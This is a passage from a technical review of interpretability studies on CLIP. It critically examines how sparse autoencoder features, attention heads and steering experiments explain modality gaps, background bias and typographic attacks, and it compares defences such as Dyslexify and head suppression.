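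The contrast is less sharp in their own figures. Even with the ordinary SAE, the ratio was above 1 in four of the six models, and removing the single-modality features reduced retrieval only slightly in five. The ordinary SAE may have behaved differently from Papadimitriou's because it was a different type, based on matching pursuit. With the aligned SAE, removing the single-modality features still noticeably reduced retrieval in CLIP ViT-B-32, so some of what connects images and captions in that model lies outside the shared features. All these tests use the SAE's reconstructions, so they miss whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct.

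Dhimoïla's team also tested both SAEs on synthetic embeddings, where the correct features are known. When shared concepts had exactly the same direction in both modalities, the aligned SAE matched the true pattern of activations with an accuracy of 0.52, compared with 0.29 for the ordinary one. When the directions differed, both reached about 0.82. This is the clearest evidence that an ordinary SAE can miss shared features, but it doesn't show which case CLIP resembles.

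### One concept, two directions?

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, argue that CLIP resembles the second case. They trained one SAE on image embeddings and another on text embeddings, then looked for image and text features that tend to be active together on matching images and texts. The activations of two features that responded to baseball, one from each SAE, had a correlation of 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58. Across CLIP and three related models, the directions differed clearly even for feature pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8.

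Some of this difference may be noise, since two SAEs trained on the same embeddings with different seeds also learn different directions. But for frequently active features in SigLIP2, the difference between seeds was much smaller than the difference between the baseball features. A constant shift between images and text is also a less likely explanation, because the SAEs had offsets that could have absorbed it. CLIP therefore probably represents some concepts along different directions in images and text.

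If so, merging an image feature and a text feature into one loses part of each embedding. Lee's team calculated this loss for a single concept whose image and text directions have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. The best shared direction lies halfway between them and loses a fraction $(1-\rho)/2$ of each embedding's squared length, which would be 21% for the baseball features. The best SAE keeps the two directions separate when the reward for sharing is weak, but switches to the shared direction once the reward passes a certain strength.

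The team's alternative is to keep the two SAEs separate and match their features afterwards, giving each image feature the text feature whose activations correlate with it best overall. In effect, this limits each feature to a single bridge. They compared the methods on CLIP ViT-B-32 by using only the feature activations to retrieve captions for COCO images and to classify ImageNet pictures:

| Method | Right caption ranked first | ImageNet accuracy |
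|---|---|---|
| One ordinary SAE | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One SAE with Dhimoïla and colleagues' reward | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One SAE with Kaushik and colleagues' penalty | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two SAEs, matched afterwards | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Matching features afterwards more than doubled the retrieval success rate without worsening reconstruction. This shows that many image features have a useful counterpart among the text features, even when an ordinary SAE doesn't merge them. The low score for Dhimoïla's method doesn't contradict that team's own results, which came from retrieval with reconstructed embeddings. Two features with similar directions can still match in that test, but here they have to be the same feature.

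The gap between image and text embeddings is a property of CLIP, since one can measure it without an SAE. But how the SAE is trained strongly affects how sharply its features divide by modality. Researchers still disagree about whether a concept such as baseball is best described as one shared direction with separate features for the modality, or as two directions that happen to be close. Each description may be right for some concepts.

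### Sparse features learned by CLIP itself

Another option is to make CLIP's own embeddings sparse, so that no SAE is needed. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) enlarged the final embedding of a ViT-L-14 from 768 to 55,296 coordinates and applied a ReLU, so that no coordinate could be negative. The rest of the training, including the contrastive loss, stayed the same. After training on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, fewer than 1% of the coordinates were active for a typical input.

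Most of these coordinates were active for both images and text, according to the same modality score that had shown a sharp division in ordinary SAEs. Shared features were already dominant after 1% of training, but what a feature represented could still change later. One represented goatees, then the actor Ryan Gosling, and finally the footballer David Beckham.

The model's design makes this result much less surprising. Different coordinates are at right angles, so an image feature on one coordinate and a text feature on another add nothing to the similarity between an image and its caption. That similarity can only be above zero if at least one coordinate is active for both, so the model has to learn shared features to match images with captions.

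It pays for this mainly in retrieval. The table compares two sparse models with an ordinary CLIP model trained as a baseline:

| Model | Active coordinates | ImageNet | Average of six classification tests | Right image for a caption | Right caption for an image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 78.0% | 75.1% | 45.5% | 62.7% |
| Sparse | 0.66% | 77.1% | 75.6% | 43.7% | 59.9% |
| Sparser | 0.47% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 41.8% | 57.0% |

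Average classification accuracy was as good as the baseline's, but retrieval on COCO got worse as the model became sparser. Qin's team suspects that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, while COCO captions often mention several things. The larger final layer gives the image encoder 14% more parameters, so it is unclear whether sparsity itself helped on the tests where the sparse models did better.

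*Sparse CLIP* shows that a model can match images and text well using mostly shared features. That result can't establish that ordinary CLIP models also do this, and the researchers caution that their findings don't transfer directly to those models.

### Image-only features and multimodal neurons

None of this refutes Goh and colleagues' claim about neurons, which concerns only the image encoder. Neuron 244 is famous for responding to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and pictures of his name. A sparse feature that responded to the same images but to no caption would have a modality score of 1, and Papadimitriou and colleagues would count it as an image-only feature.

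Conversely, both encoders could share a feature that is active for photographs of dogs and captions about dogs but doesn't respond to a cartoon dog or to the word "dog" on a sign. COCO consists mostly of everyday photographs, so modality scores computed on it can't show which features respond across depictions.

In *Sparse CLIP*, the images that most activate the "dog" and "cat" features include realistic photographs, abstract logos and written text. The same features also respond to the matching words in the text encoder. Qin and colleagues chose these features as examples, so the examples don't show how common such features are, even in a model trained to have them.

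## Does changing a head or a sparse feature change the output as its label predicts?

Most of the labels discussed so far describe what activates a unit. If a sparse feature's top images all show ducks, "duck" is a natural name for it, but the name also suggests that raising the feature's activation should make CLIP's output match "duck" better. Top images can't confirm this, because the SAE's encoder determines when the feature is active, while the feature's direction in the decoder determines what it adds. If nearly every duck in the training images sits on a pond, the feature could be active for ducks and still add something closer to "pond". Testing this requires changing the activation, for example while CLIP processes a picture of a car, and checking which words the output then matches better.

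*Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that coherent top images may not show whether a feature influences what the model does. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) requires any explanation of a vision model to be testable through controlled experiments. In such a test, the output has to change as the label predicts, and even that is weak evidence for the label if changing an unrelated unit has the same effect.

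### What causes a feature to activate

Top images can also mislead about what activates a feature, because the cause may lie outside the patch where the feature is active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained SAEs on the patches of a ViT-L-14 and traced each activation back through the network to score how much each input patch contributed. A feature they named "Despair" was most active on a patch of background floor, but they traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature was active only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

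Han and colleagues checked these traces by starting with a blank image and inserting the original patches one by one, most important first. The feature's activation recovered much faster when they ranked patches by the trace than when they ranked them by where the feature was active. They then inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Features whose active patches didn't match the patches causing the activation were rare before layer 9 and most common in layer 22, at about 14%. They admit that this count is subjective, but it suggests that activation maps are a fair guide for most features.

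The insertion test measures how the feature responds to a change in the image. Testing what the feature does requires changing the feature itself and measuring the effect on the output.

### Removing the location heads

The best-known experiment of this kind on attention heads uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from photographs and pasted onto other backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, but models often rely on the background instead of the bird. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

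Gandelsman and colleagues read the TextSpan descriptions of the heads, marked those that seemed to respond to geographic location or kind of place, and mean-ablated their direct contributions. If the labels are right, CLIP should then rely less on the background. For comparison, they removed ten random heads, repeated this five times and kept the best result.

| Model | Location heads removed | Best of five random removals | Original |
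|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L-14 | 72.9% | 57.7% | 47.7% |
| ViT-B-16 | 57.5% | 52.3% | 45.6% |
| ViT-H-14 | 43.3% | 37.0% | 37.2% |

In ViT-L-14, removing location heads raised worst-group accuracy by 25.2 points, but the best of five random removals raised it by 10.0 without using any labels. About 15 points is therefore a better estimate of the labels' contribution, and only about 5 in ViT-B-16. Taking the best of five trials makes the random baseline demanding, but it would be less so if the random heads came from all layers, since heads before the last four layers have almost no direct effect on the output. Removing heads with another clear label, such as colour, would be a more informative comparison, because it would show whether the *location* label matters or whether removing any specialized late head helps.

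The small gain in ViT-H-14 looks like a failure of the labels, but the results for each group suggest otherwise:

| Bird and background | ViT-L-14, before | ViT-L-14, after | ViT-H-14, before | ViT-H-14, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 93.1% | 92.1% | 69.8% | 62.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 66.2% | 77.8% | 37.2% | 43.3% |
| Landbird on water | 47.7% | 72.9% | 71.0% | 87.9% |
| Landbird on land | 94.8% | 94.9% | 96.4% | 98.0% |

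The accuracy gap between the two backgrounds for the same kind of bird is a more direct measure of reliance on the background. Averaged over both kinds of bird, this gap roughly halved in all three models, falling from 37 to 18 points in ViT-L-14, from 29 to 15 in ViT-H-14 and from 37 to 18 in ViT-B-16. ViT-H-14 also misclassifies many waterbirds as landbirds on either background. This error keeps the worst group's accuracy low, and removing location heads can't be expected to fix it.

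Overall accuracy rose by 7 to 11 points, so these differences are unlikely to have shrunk because general damage to the model made every group equally bad. The main side effect also fits the label. Accuracy on waterbirds on water fell by 1.0 to 7.5 points in all three models, as expected if they lost a background cue that had been helping. This is fairly good evidence that the location labels describe what the heads do. It would be stronger with the same breakdown for the random removals, which might also have reduced the differences.

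About half of the background's effect remained. The experiment removed only what the chosen heads add directly to the output, so information about the background could still reach the output through other heads. The background may be a minor part of what some of these heads encode, in which case a label based on their top few texts would leave it out.

### Steering LLaVA with a single feature

In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach's team tested sparse features by using them to change the text that LLaVA, a language model that receives CLIP's patch tokens, generates about a picture. They inserted an SAE after layer 22 of CLIP's image encoder, set one feature to a chosen value $\alpha$ on every token, and passed the decoded tokens to the language model.

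The researchers gave LLaVA a blank white image, asked for a short love poem, and gradually raised a feature whose top images show pencils. The poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. Negative values had the opposite effect. When the researchers lowered a "knife" feature for a photograph of a cutting board with knives and strawberries, LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

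For a larger test, the researchers set one feature at a time to 100 and asked LLaVA to name what the image shows in exactly one word. They used CLIP to measure how similar the answer was to the 16 images that most activate that feature. This is close to the ideal test of a label because it compares what a feature causes with what activates it.

| Input | Features tested | Without steering | With steering |
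|---|---|---|---|
| Blank white image | 1,000 | 0.212 | 0.259 |
| 1,000 ImageNet pictures | 10 | 0.211 | 0.263 |

Pictures paired with a random ImageNet class name score 0.185 on this scale, and pictures paired with the right name score 0.283. Pach and colleagues report a relative improvement of about 22% "when considering the range", but 22% is the increase over the starting value of 0.212. The gain on the blank image is about 48% of the range from 0.185 to 0.283. Steering moved the answers' score from roughly a quarter of the way up that range to three quarters.

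The study didn't steer with random directions or the original coordinates, so it can't show that sparse features steer better than other units. The lack of a random control is a smaller problem for the claim that the features do what their images suggest. If steering only made LLaVA name some arbitrary object instead of a white surface, the score should have moved towards 0.185, but it rose instead. Random directions also did much worse than sparse features in Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments.

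A more important limit is that the blank-image test covered only the first 1,000 of the SAE's 65,536 features. The SAE is a Matryoshka SAE, and all 1,000 belong to its first group of 4,096, whose features tend to be broad. The result may not hold for the narrower features in later groups.

Reconstruction error complicates the experiment as well. Let $e_i$ be the part of token $v_i$ that the SAE fails to reconstruct, $a_i^k$ the original activation of feature $k$, and $d_k$ its direction. The language model then receives

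$$\hat v_i = v_i - e_i + (\alpha - a_i^k)\,d_k$$

The last term is the intended change, but the token also loses $e_i$. This loss could be large, because the team's SAEs for the final embedding missed a third of the variance at the same sparsity. If the unsteered answers came from LLaVA without an SAE, the loss causes some of the difference between the steered and unsteered answers. It can hardly explain why the answers moved towards the chosen feature's images, but it could easily explain why LLaVA stops mentioning a small object.

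One simple remedy is to add only the last term to the original token, which leaves the error in place. Another is to compare steering with a plain reconstruction, which *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) includes as a separate mode of its steering algorithm. The steering algorithm improved ViT-L-14's accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than in the smaller ViT-B-16. It doesn't use the features' labels, so the improvement is evidence that sparse features affect the output, but not that they do so as their labels predict.

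### How many units can steer CLIP?

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) compare SAE features with the original units, which the LLaVA experiment did not do. They trained SAEs with 49,152 features on the residual stream of a ViT-B-32 and measured how CLIP's choice among 5,000 words changes when they set one feature to a fixed value on every patch. They chose a value of 150, above which the output no longer changed.

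With $P_I(t)$ for the probability that CLIP gives to word $t$ for image $I$, and $\tilde P_I(t)$ for the probability after steering, their steerability score is in effect

$$S_f = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{I\in\mathcal{I}}\ \sum_{t\in V}\big(\tilde P_I(t)-P_I(t)\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of test images and $V$ the vocabulary. If the original probabilities are spread thinly over many words, the score depends mainly on how few words receive the probability after steering:

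| Probabilities after steering | Score |
|---|---|
| All on "dragon" | about 1 |
| Half on "tree", half on "forest" | about 0.5 |
| Half on "carrot", half on "organization" | about 0.5 |
| Equal shares for ten words | about 0.1 |

The researchers call a unit steerable if it scores above 0.10. In the last of the model's 12 layers (layer 11, counting from 0), 1,322 of the 12,000 sampled features (11%) were steerable. About 100 of these were "perfectly" steerable, including one that moved all the probability to "dragon". In the deeper layers, 10 to 15% of features were typically steerable.

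The share was similar for the original units. Joseph and colleagues call these neurons, but they appear to be coordinates of the residual stream, so the study doesn't show how steerable CLIP's MLP neurons are. Coordinates had the lowest monosemanticity scores of any units in the earlier comparison, yet a coordinate seems about as likely as a sparse feature to push CLIP towards a few words.

The SAE's advantage is its number of features. In a sample of a quarter of the units in layer 11, steering with 192 coordinates reached about 50 of the 5,000 words, and steering with 12,288 sparse features reached about 550. The SAE reached about 11 times as many words with 64 times as many units. Coordinates reached more words per unit, partly because a larger set contains more features that lead to the same word. A set of 12,288 random directions would be the natural control, since it would separate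 the benefit of learned directions from the benefit of having many.

Steerability also doesn't measure whether a label is right. As the third row of the table shows, a unit that promotes "carrot" and "organization" equally scores as high as one that promotes two related words. Joseph and colleagues point out this limitation and suggest a possible correction, which they leave for future work. A low score can also mislead. One feature never converged on a single word, but the words it promoted included "sand", "desert", "beach" and "ground", which mostly fit one theme. The vocabulary may have lacked the right word for it.

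Most features fell below the threshold, which could mean that they do little, that they work only in combination, or that a value of 150 puts the network in a state that no real image produces. The last possibility also affects the features that passed, so even the dragon feature's result doesn't show how much the feature contributes when CLIP processes an ordinary picture of a dragon.

### Suppressing hair colour and backgrounds

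Setting a feature to zero avoids extreme values, because most features are at zero for most images anyway. Joseph's team used this to reduce misleading cues in two tasks. One was Waterbirds, and the other was to classify celebrity portraits from the CelebA dataset as male or female, with blond hair as the misleading cue. (They also suppressed features that respond to written words, as a defence against typographic attacks.)

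They selected features by activation, not by name. For CelebA, they took every feature whose average activation was higher for blond people than for others by more than a threshold $\tau$, and set these features to zero in one layer at a time. A search on validation images determined $\tau$. In the strict version of the search, the threshold had to serve both overall and worst-group accuracy. The relaxed version allowed other groups to lose up to 4% in accuracy if the worst group gained. The table shows the highest worst-group accuracy in any layer, for any of the SAEs the team tried:

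| Units set to zero | CelebA, strict | CelebA, relaxed | Waterbirds, strict | Waterbirds, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 77.8% | 22.4% | 22.4% |
| Selected sparse features | 81.1% | 86.7% | 24.6% | 36.6% |
| Random sparse features | 77.8% | 78.9% | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| Selected coordinates | 78.9% | 80.6% | 22.4% | 22.4% |

Removing the features that are more active for blond hair helped the classifier, so they seem to carry the cue that misleads it. Removing the selected coordinates helped less on CelebA and not at all on Waterbirds, presumably because each coordinate also carries information the classifier needs.

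The strict CelebA result is weaker than it looks. The published accuracies for the worst group change in steps of 0.56 points, which implies a group of 180 images, so the gain from 77.8% to 81.1% is only six more images classified correctly. The SAE also had more chances to succeed, because the table takes the best of up to five SAEs per layer, while there is only one set of coordinates. The relaxed gain of 16 images is more convincing.

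The random control is also weak. The SAE activates only 64 of its 49,152 features per token, so a randomly chosen feature is inactive almost everywhere, and setting it to zero there changes nothing. Random features that are active as often as the selected ones would make a better control. Still, reconstruction error probably played little part in these results, because accuracy stayed at or very near the original value after most of the random removals. If the SAE's imperfect reconstruction had replaced CLIP's activations, accuracy would have shifted even with random features.

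The best layers for CelebA were 7 and 8 under the strict condition and 9 under the relaxed one. For Waterbirds they were 2 and 5. Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before they mix with other information, and local details such as hair in later ones. This is plausible, but two tasks and some very small gains are very weak evidence for it.

As a side effect, overall accuracy rose slightly in the best cases. For Waterbirds, the gain is smaller than the paper's main table suggests. The table pairs the strict worst-group result of 24.6% with an overall accuracy of 71.95%, but the appendix shows that these come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 24.6% had an overall accuracy of 68.99%, barely above the original 68.81%. These tests also don't measure what CLIP loses elsewhere, such as how well it still recognizes blond hair when a user asks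 about it.

The gains on Waterbirds are much smaller than those from removing location heads in ViT-L-14, but this doesn't show that heads are the better unit, because the studies used different CLIP models with very different starting accuracies. None of this work compares the two interventions on the same model.

### Fine-tuning CLIP through its features

Fine-tuning, which trains a model further for a particular task, permanently changes CLIP's weights and so changes the vectors that an SAE was trained to reconstruct. In *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026) found that after ordinary fine-tuning of a ViT-B-16 on ImageNet, only 19% of the sparse features that had been active for an image were still active. The old SAE reconstructed the new vectors less accurately than a constant vector would have. Labels given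 to features before fine-tuning are therefore of little use afterwards.

Their method, SAE-FT, keeps the SAE fixed and adds two penalties to the classification loss $L_{\text{class}}$:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\lVert \Delta r - W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\Delta s\rVert_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{k:\,s_k^0=0}|s_k|$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the change in an image's vector from fine-tuning, $\Delta s$ is the change in its feature activations, and $p$ is the number of features. The first penalty discourages changes that the SAE's directions can't express. The second discourages activating features that were inactive for the image in the original model ($s_k^0=0$), but still lets CLIP strengthen or weaken the features it already used for that image.

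The researchers tested the result on four variants of ImageNet, including sketches and other unusual pictures, where fine-tuned models tend to do badly. They compared SAE-FT with an L2 penalty, which limits the size of $\Delta r$ without using an SAE:

| Model | Average accuracy on the four variants | Original features still active | Variance the SAE misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 59.5% | 100% | 22% |
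| Ordinary fine-tuning | 59.1% | 19% | 128% |
| L2 penalty | 64.5% | 67% | 23% |
| SAE-FT | 64.6% | 78% | 25% |

Almost all of the improvement in accuracy comes from keeping the vectors close to the original ones, which doesn't require sparse features. A penalty based on principal components also reached 64.5%, and Morelli and colleagues call their gain over such methods marginal. SAE-FT did better on iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs that the original CLIP classifies poorly. On its shifted test images, SAE-FT had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 38.1, compared with 34.7 for the L2 penalty. The standard deviation over three runs was 1.6, so the difference is probably real, but it comes from a single dataset.

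SAE-FT preserves more of the original features than the L2 penalty does, although the second penalty trains it to do so. The claimed benefit is that people can see what fine-tuning changed. In one example, the original CLIP misclassified a pirate ship as a schooner, and its strongest feature was associated with schooners. After SAE-FT, the model classified the ship correctly, and its strongest feature was associated with pirate ships.

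This explanation fits the labels well, but the evidence for it is only observational. Fine-tuning changed many activations at once, so the pirate-ship feature may have risen along with whatever corrected the answer. To test the explanation, one could set that feature alone back to its old activation and check whether the answer returns to "schooner".

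## Which parts of CLIP read written words in an image?

The different descriptions of CLIP can be compared by how they explain typographic attacks. Goh and colleagues attributed these attacks to multimodal neurons but didn't test that explanation inside the network. Later studies switched off attention heads or sparse features. In the vision transformers they tested, a small number of heads carries most of a printed word's influence on the output, and CLIP recognizes objects nearly as well without those heads. These results don't establish whether the word "pizza" and a photograph of a pizza activate the same unit somewhere in the network.

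### How a word reaches the class token

Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, first looked for the layers where information about a written word appears. They printed a wrong class name at a random place on each image in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear probes on the class token at every layer of five OpenCLIP vision transformers. One probe predicted the object and the other predicted the printed word.

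The object probe improved gradually across layers. The word probe did poorly in the first half of the network and then improved sharply, reaching over 99% accuracy at the last layer of every model. Within a layer, both probes usually became more accurate after the attention step and less accurate after the MLP step. Hufe's team concluded that attention layers add information about the word to the class token, while MLP layers remove or obscure it.

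The conclusion about attention partly follows from the architecture, since information about a word in the image can reach the class token only through attention. But MLPs also process the image patches, where the team placed no probes, and neurons there could recognize letters or whole words before an attention head moves the result to the class token. The conclusion about MLPs is less certain, because a linear probe can miss information that is still present but not linearly encoded.

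### Choosing heads by their attention

To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs. For each head, they measured how much of the class token's attention to the image patches falls on the text:

$$T = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} a_t(x)}{\sum_{t} a_t(x)}$$

Here $a_t(x)$ is the attention to patch $t$ of image $x$. In ViT-B, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. All of them were in the second half of the network, and the word probe improved rapidly only after these heads.

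Because the text was always at the bottom, a head that simply favours the bottom of every image would also score highly. The score therefore only decides the order in which the method tests the heads:

1. Take the head with the highest score that has not been tested yet.
2. Set its contribution to the class token to zero, and measure accuracy on attacked and clean images.
3. Leave the head off if accuracy on attacked images rises. Otherwise switch it back on.
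4. Stop when clean accuracy would fall by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row have failed to help.

The next table shows the results on ImageNet-100. For comparison, the team also ran a text detector on the attacked images and blurred whatever it found.

| Model | Heads switched off | Attacked, original model | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Clean, original model | Clean, heads off |
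|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 82.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% | 85.1% | 84.7% |

(The appendix says that 29 heads are 10.1% of those in ViT-L, but it counts only 12 heads per layer. With 16 per layer, the share is 7.6%.)

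Blurring gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy can return once the word is unreadable. Switching off the heads recovered 67% to 92% as much accuracy as blurring did, so most of the attack's effect seems to pass through these few heads. Blurring is the better defence on this test, but it requires processing every image and doesn't help explain how CLIP works. On three smaller datasets of real attacks, mostly words on sticky notes, switching off the heads raised accuracy by 9 to 31 points.

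The procedure stops before the loss on clean ImageNet-100 images reaches one point, so that loss is small by design. A head essential for both reading and recognizing objects would have ended the search instead of joining the list. Other datasets are a fairer test, and the losses there were also small, at most 1.7 points (for ViT-L on types of aircraft).

Reading accuracy fell much more. Hufe's team showed the models photographs of single words and gave them a list of possible answers. Without the heads, ViT-B's accuracy with the shorter list fell from 55.5% to 25.0% and ViT-H's from 63.5% to 51.3%. The heads clearly matter for reading, but ViT-H still picked the right word about half the time without its 24 heads, so they can't be the only parts that read words.

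The team also adjusted the heads gradually instead of switching them off. The attack succeeded less often as the class token kept more of its attention on itself in these heads, and shifting attention back to the patches strengthened the attack. This is good evidence that the heads transmit the word. Some of this adjustment seems to happen without intervention, since the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, head 5 of layer 6, attends more to the patches when an image contains text, including watermarks in ordinary photographs.

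### A separate sparse encoder for each head

Attention weights show which patches a head draws on, but not what it takes from them. Liu and colleagues, in their *Label-Free Localization* paper, combined the division into heads with sparse features to find out. They used a sparse transcoder, which works like an SAE but predicts a later activation instead of reconstructing its input. Let $x_i$ be the output of head $i$ before the layer combines its heads, and $o$ the vector that the attention layer then adds to the residual stream. The transcoder computes

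$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big([W_1x_1,\ \dots,\ W_hx_h] + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat o = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training minimizes $\lVert o-\hat o\rVert_2^2$. Each encoder $W_i$ receives the output of only one head, so every sparse feature belongs to exactly one head, while the decoder combines features from all of them. A head with a 64-dimensional output gets 1,024 features, and 128 features may be active across the whole layer at once. The team trained these transcoders on unlabelled ImageNet images, for the last fifth of the layers in five OpenCLIP models.

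They then scored the features in two ways. The Clarity Score is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings $e_i$ of the $N$ images that activate a feature:

$$\mathrm{CS} = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\cos(e_i, e_j)$$

This score resembles the MonoSemanticity score, which underrates some features because images with one meaning can look very different. A low score is useful here because it can indicate a feature for written text, which responds to images that have little in common except lettering. One such feature responded to unrelated pictures containing similar words, such as "Tamron" and "Tabor", much like the ResNet neuron for Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip.

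The Text Attribution Score measures whether a feature's activation comes from the text in the image. Suppose the head gives token $j$ the attention weight $a_j$, and $g_j$ is how well the information from that token matches the feature. The match for the whole head is $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$. If the head's raw attention score for token $j$ (before the weights are made to sum to one) increases slightly, $b$ changes at the rate

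$$\frac{\partial b}{\partial s_j} = a_j\,(g_j - b)$$

A token's value is positive if the token supports the feature more than the average token does. The Text Attribution Score is the average of the positive values over the patches that contain text. The normalized version divides this score by the sum of the averages for text and non-text patches, which gives a number between 0 and 1. Each test image has a random word in a strip along one of its four sides, so a head that favours the bottom of the image gains no advantage.

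For example, take a head that gives half its attention to a patch with a word on it, and two of its features:

| Patch | Attention | Match with feature A | Attribution for A | Match with feature B | Attribution for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 0.5 | 4 | 1.0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Object | 0.25 | 1 | −0.25 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Background | 0.25 | −1 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.25 |

The normalized score is 1 for feature A and 0 for feature B. Hufe and colleagues' score depends only on the attention weights, so it could not be used to distinguish the two.

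### Do heads specialize in text?

Liu's team scored each head by averaging the scores of its features. In late layers, heads with a high Text Attribution Score tended to have a low Clarity Score, so either score can be used to find largely the same text-processing heads. In ViT-B/16, two example features from reading heads both had a normalized Text Attribution Score of 0.92, with Clarity Scores of 0.23 and 0.27. Two features for objects had Text Attribution Scores of 0.07 and 0.08 and Clarity Scores of 0.70 and 0.72.

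The paper describes the features of individual heads as overwhelmingly of one type. Averages only weakly support this, because a head with equal numbers of both types would have a middling average, and the method assigns no role to heads with middling averages. It is safer to say that some late heads specialize in text than that every head either reads text or recognizes objects.

The scores may also detect something simpler than reading. The Text Attribution Score ranked the heads similarly when scrambled letter shapes replaced the words, with a rank correlation of 0.98 in ViT-B/16 and 0.79 in ViT-H/14. The score therefore finds heads that respond to script, whether or not it spells anything. In ViT-B/16, even a blank strip along the edge produced a ranking that predicted the heads' effects about as well as real words did, so some of that model's reading heads may just respond to borders.

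The ranking is at least highly reproducible. When the team retrained the ViT-B/16 transcoders with two other random seeds, the Clarity Score rankings correlated with each other at 0.989 or higher. Individual sparse features can change considerably between training runs, but the heads are fixed, and averaging over many features evens out the differences.

### What suppressing the heads does

Researchers had already tried several ways to defend CLIP without locating the parts that read text. Joseph and colleagues list a learned transformation of CLIP's output; fine-tuning on attacked images, then mixing the original model's weights back in; and Defense-Prefix, which inserts a learned token before each class name. Defense-Prefix leaves the image encoder unchanged, so it can work only if the image vector still contains enough information about the object after an attack.

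Liu's team selected heads with an unusually low Clarity Score or high Text Attribution Score for their layer. In these heads, they moved all the class token's attention from the patches to the class token itself. The table gives accuracy averaged over five models. The last column is for ImageNet pictures to which an image-editing model had added words as neon signs, billboards, watermarks and so on.

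| Method | Clean ImageNet-100 | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Heads with low Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% | 75.3% |
| Heads with high Text Attribution Score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |

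The improvement of up to 46.9% reported in the abstract is in percentage points. It comes from ViT-H/14 on the Disentangling dataset, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The dataset is small, and the 95% confidence interval for this gain runs from 39.4 to 54.4 points.

Judging by the published percentages, the team also appears to have tested its own method on 160 of the dataset's images, but Defense-Prefix and Dyslexify on all 180. Results from another paper by the same group, which uses all 180, suggest that the original models classify nearly all of the 20 extra images correctly. If so, the mismatch makes the team's gain look a few points larger than it would on the full dataset, but it favours the two older defences in the comparison.

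The claimed loss of up to 1% on clean images is an average. Selecting heads by Clarity Score lowered ViT-bigG/14's accuracy by 3.3 points. A variant that suppresses a head only when its contribution is unusually large compared with its contribution on text-free images reduced this loss to 0.4 points and the average loss to 0.2. But it also protected less, and average accuracy on Disentangling fell from 82.4% to 76.8%.

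As a control, Liu and colleagues suppressed 20 random sets of late heads in each model, each the same size as the set chosen by Clarity Score. Suppressing random sets changed each model's accuracy on edited ImageNet by an average of between −5.1 and +7.9 points, while suppressing the chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3. In every model, suppressing the chosen heads raised accuracy more than suppressing the best random set, though by only 0.2 points in ViT-bigG/14. Suppressing random sets lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.9 to 11.6 points on average.

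This is better evidence than Hufe's that reading and recognizing objects depend on different heads. Selecting heads by Clarity Score doesn't involve measuring their effect on accuracy, so it could easily have picked heads that CLIP needs to recognize objects, but it mostly didn't.

### Are the sparse features necessary?

Liu and colleagues also trained one dictionary for all the heads in a layer, with the same number of features, and assigned each feature to the head that contributed most to it. They then compared several ways of ranking heads. The correlations below measure how well each ranking predicts the accuracy recovered by suppressing single heads. The gains are from suppressing the selected heads together.

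| Ranking | Correlation, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-H/14 | Gain in points, ViT-B/16 | Gain in points, ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity Score, separate encoders | 0.712 | 0.404 | 19.1 | 14.9 |
| Clarity Score, one dictionary | 0.494 | 0.116 | not tested | not tested |
| Text Attribution Score, separate encoders | 0.569 | 0.350 | 12.5 | 15.3 |
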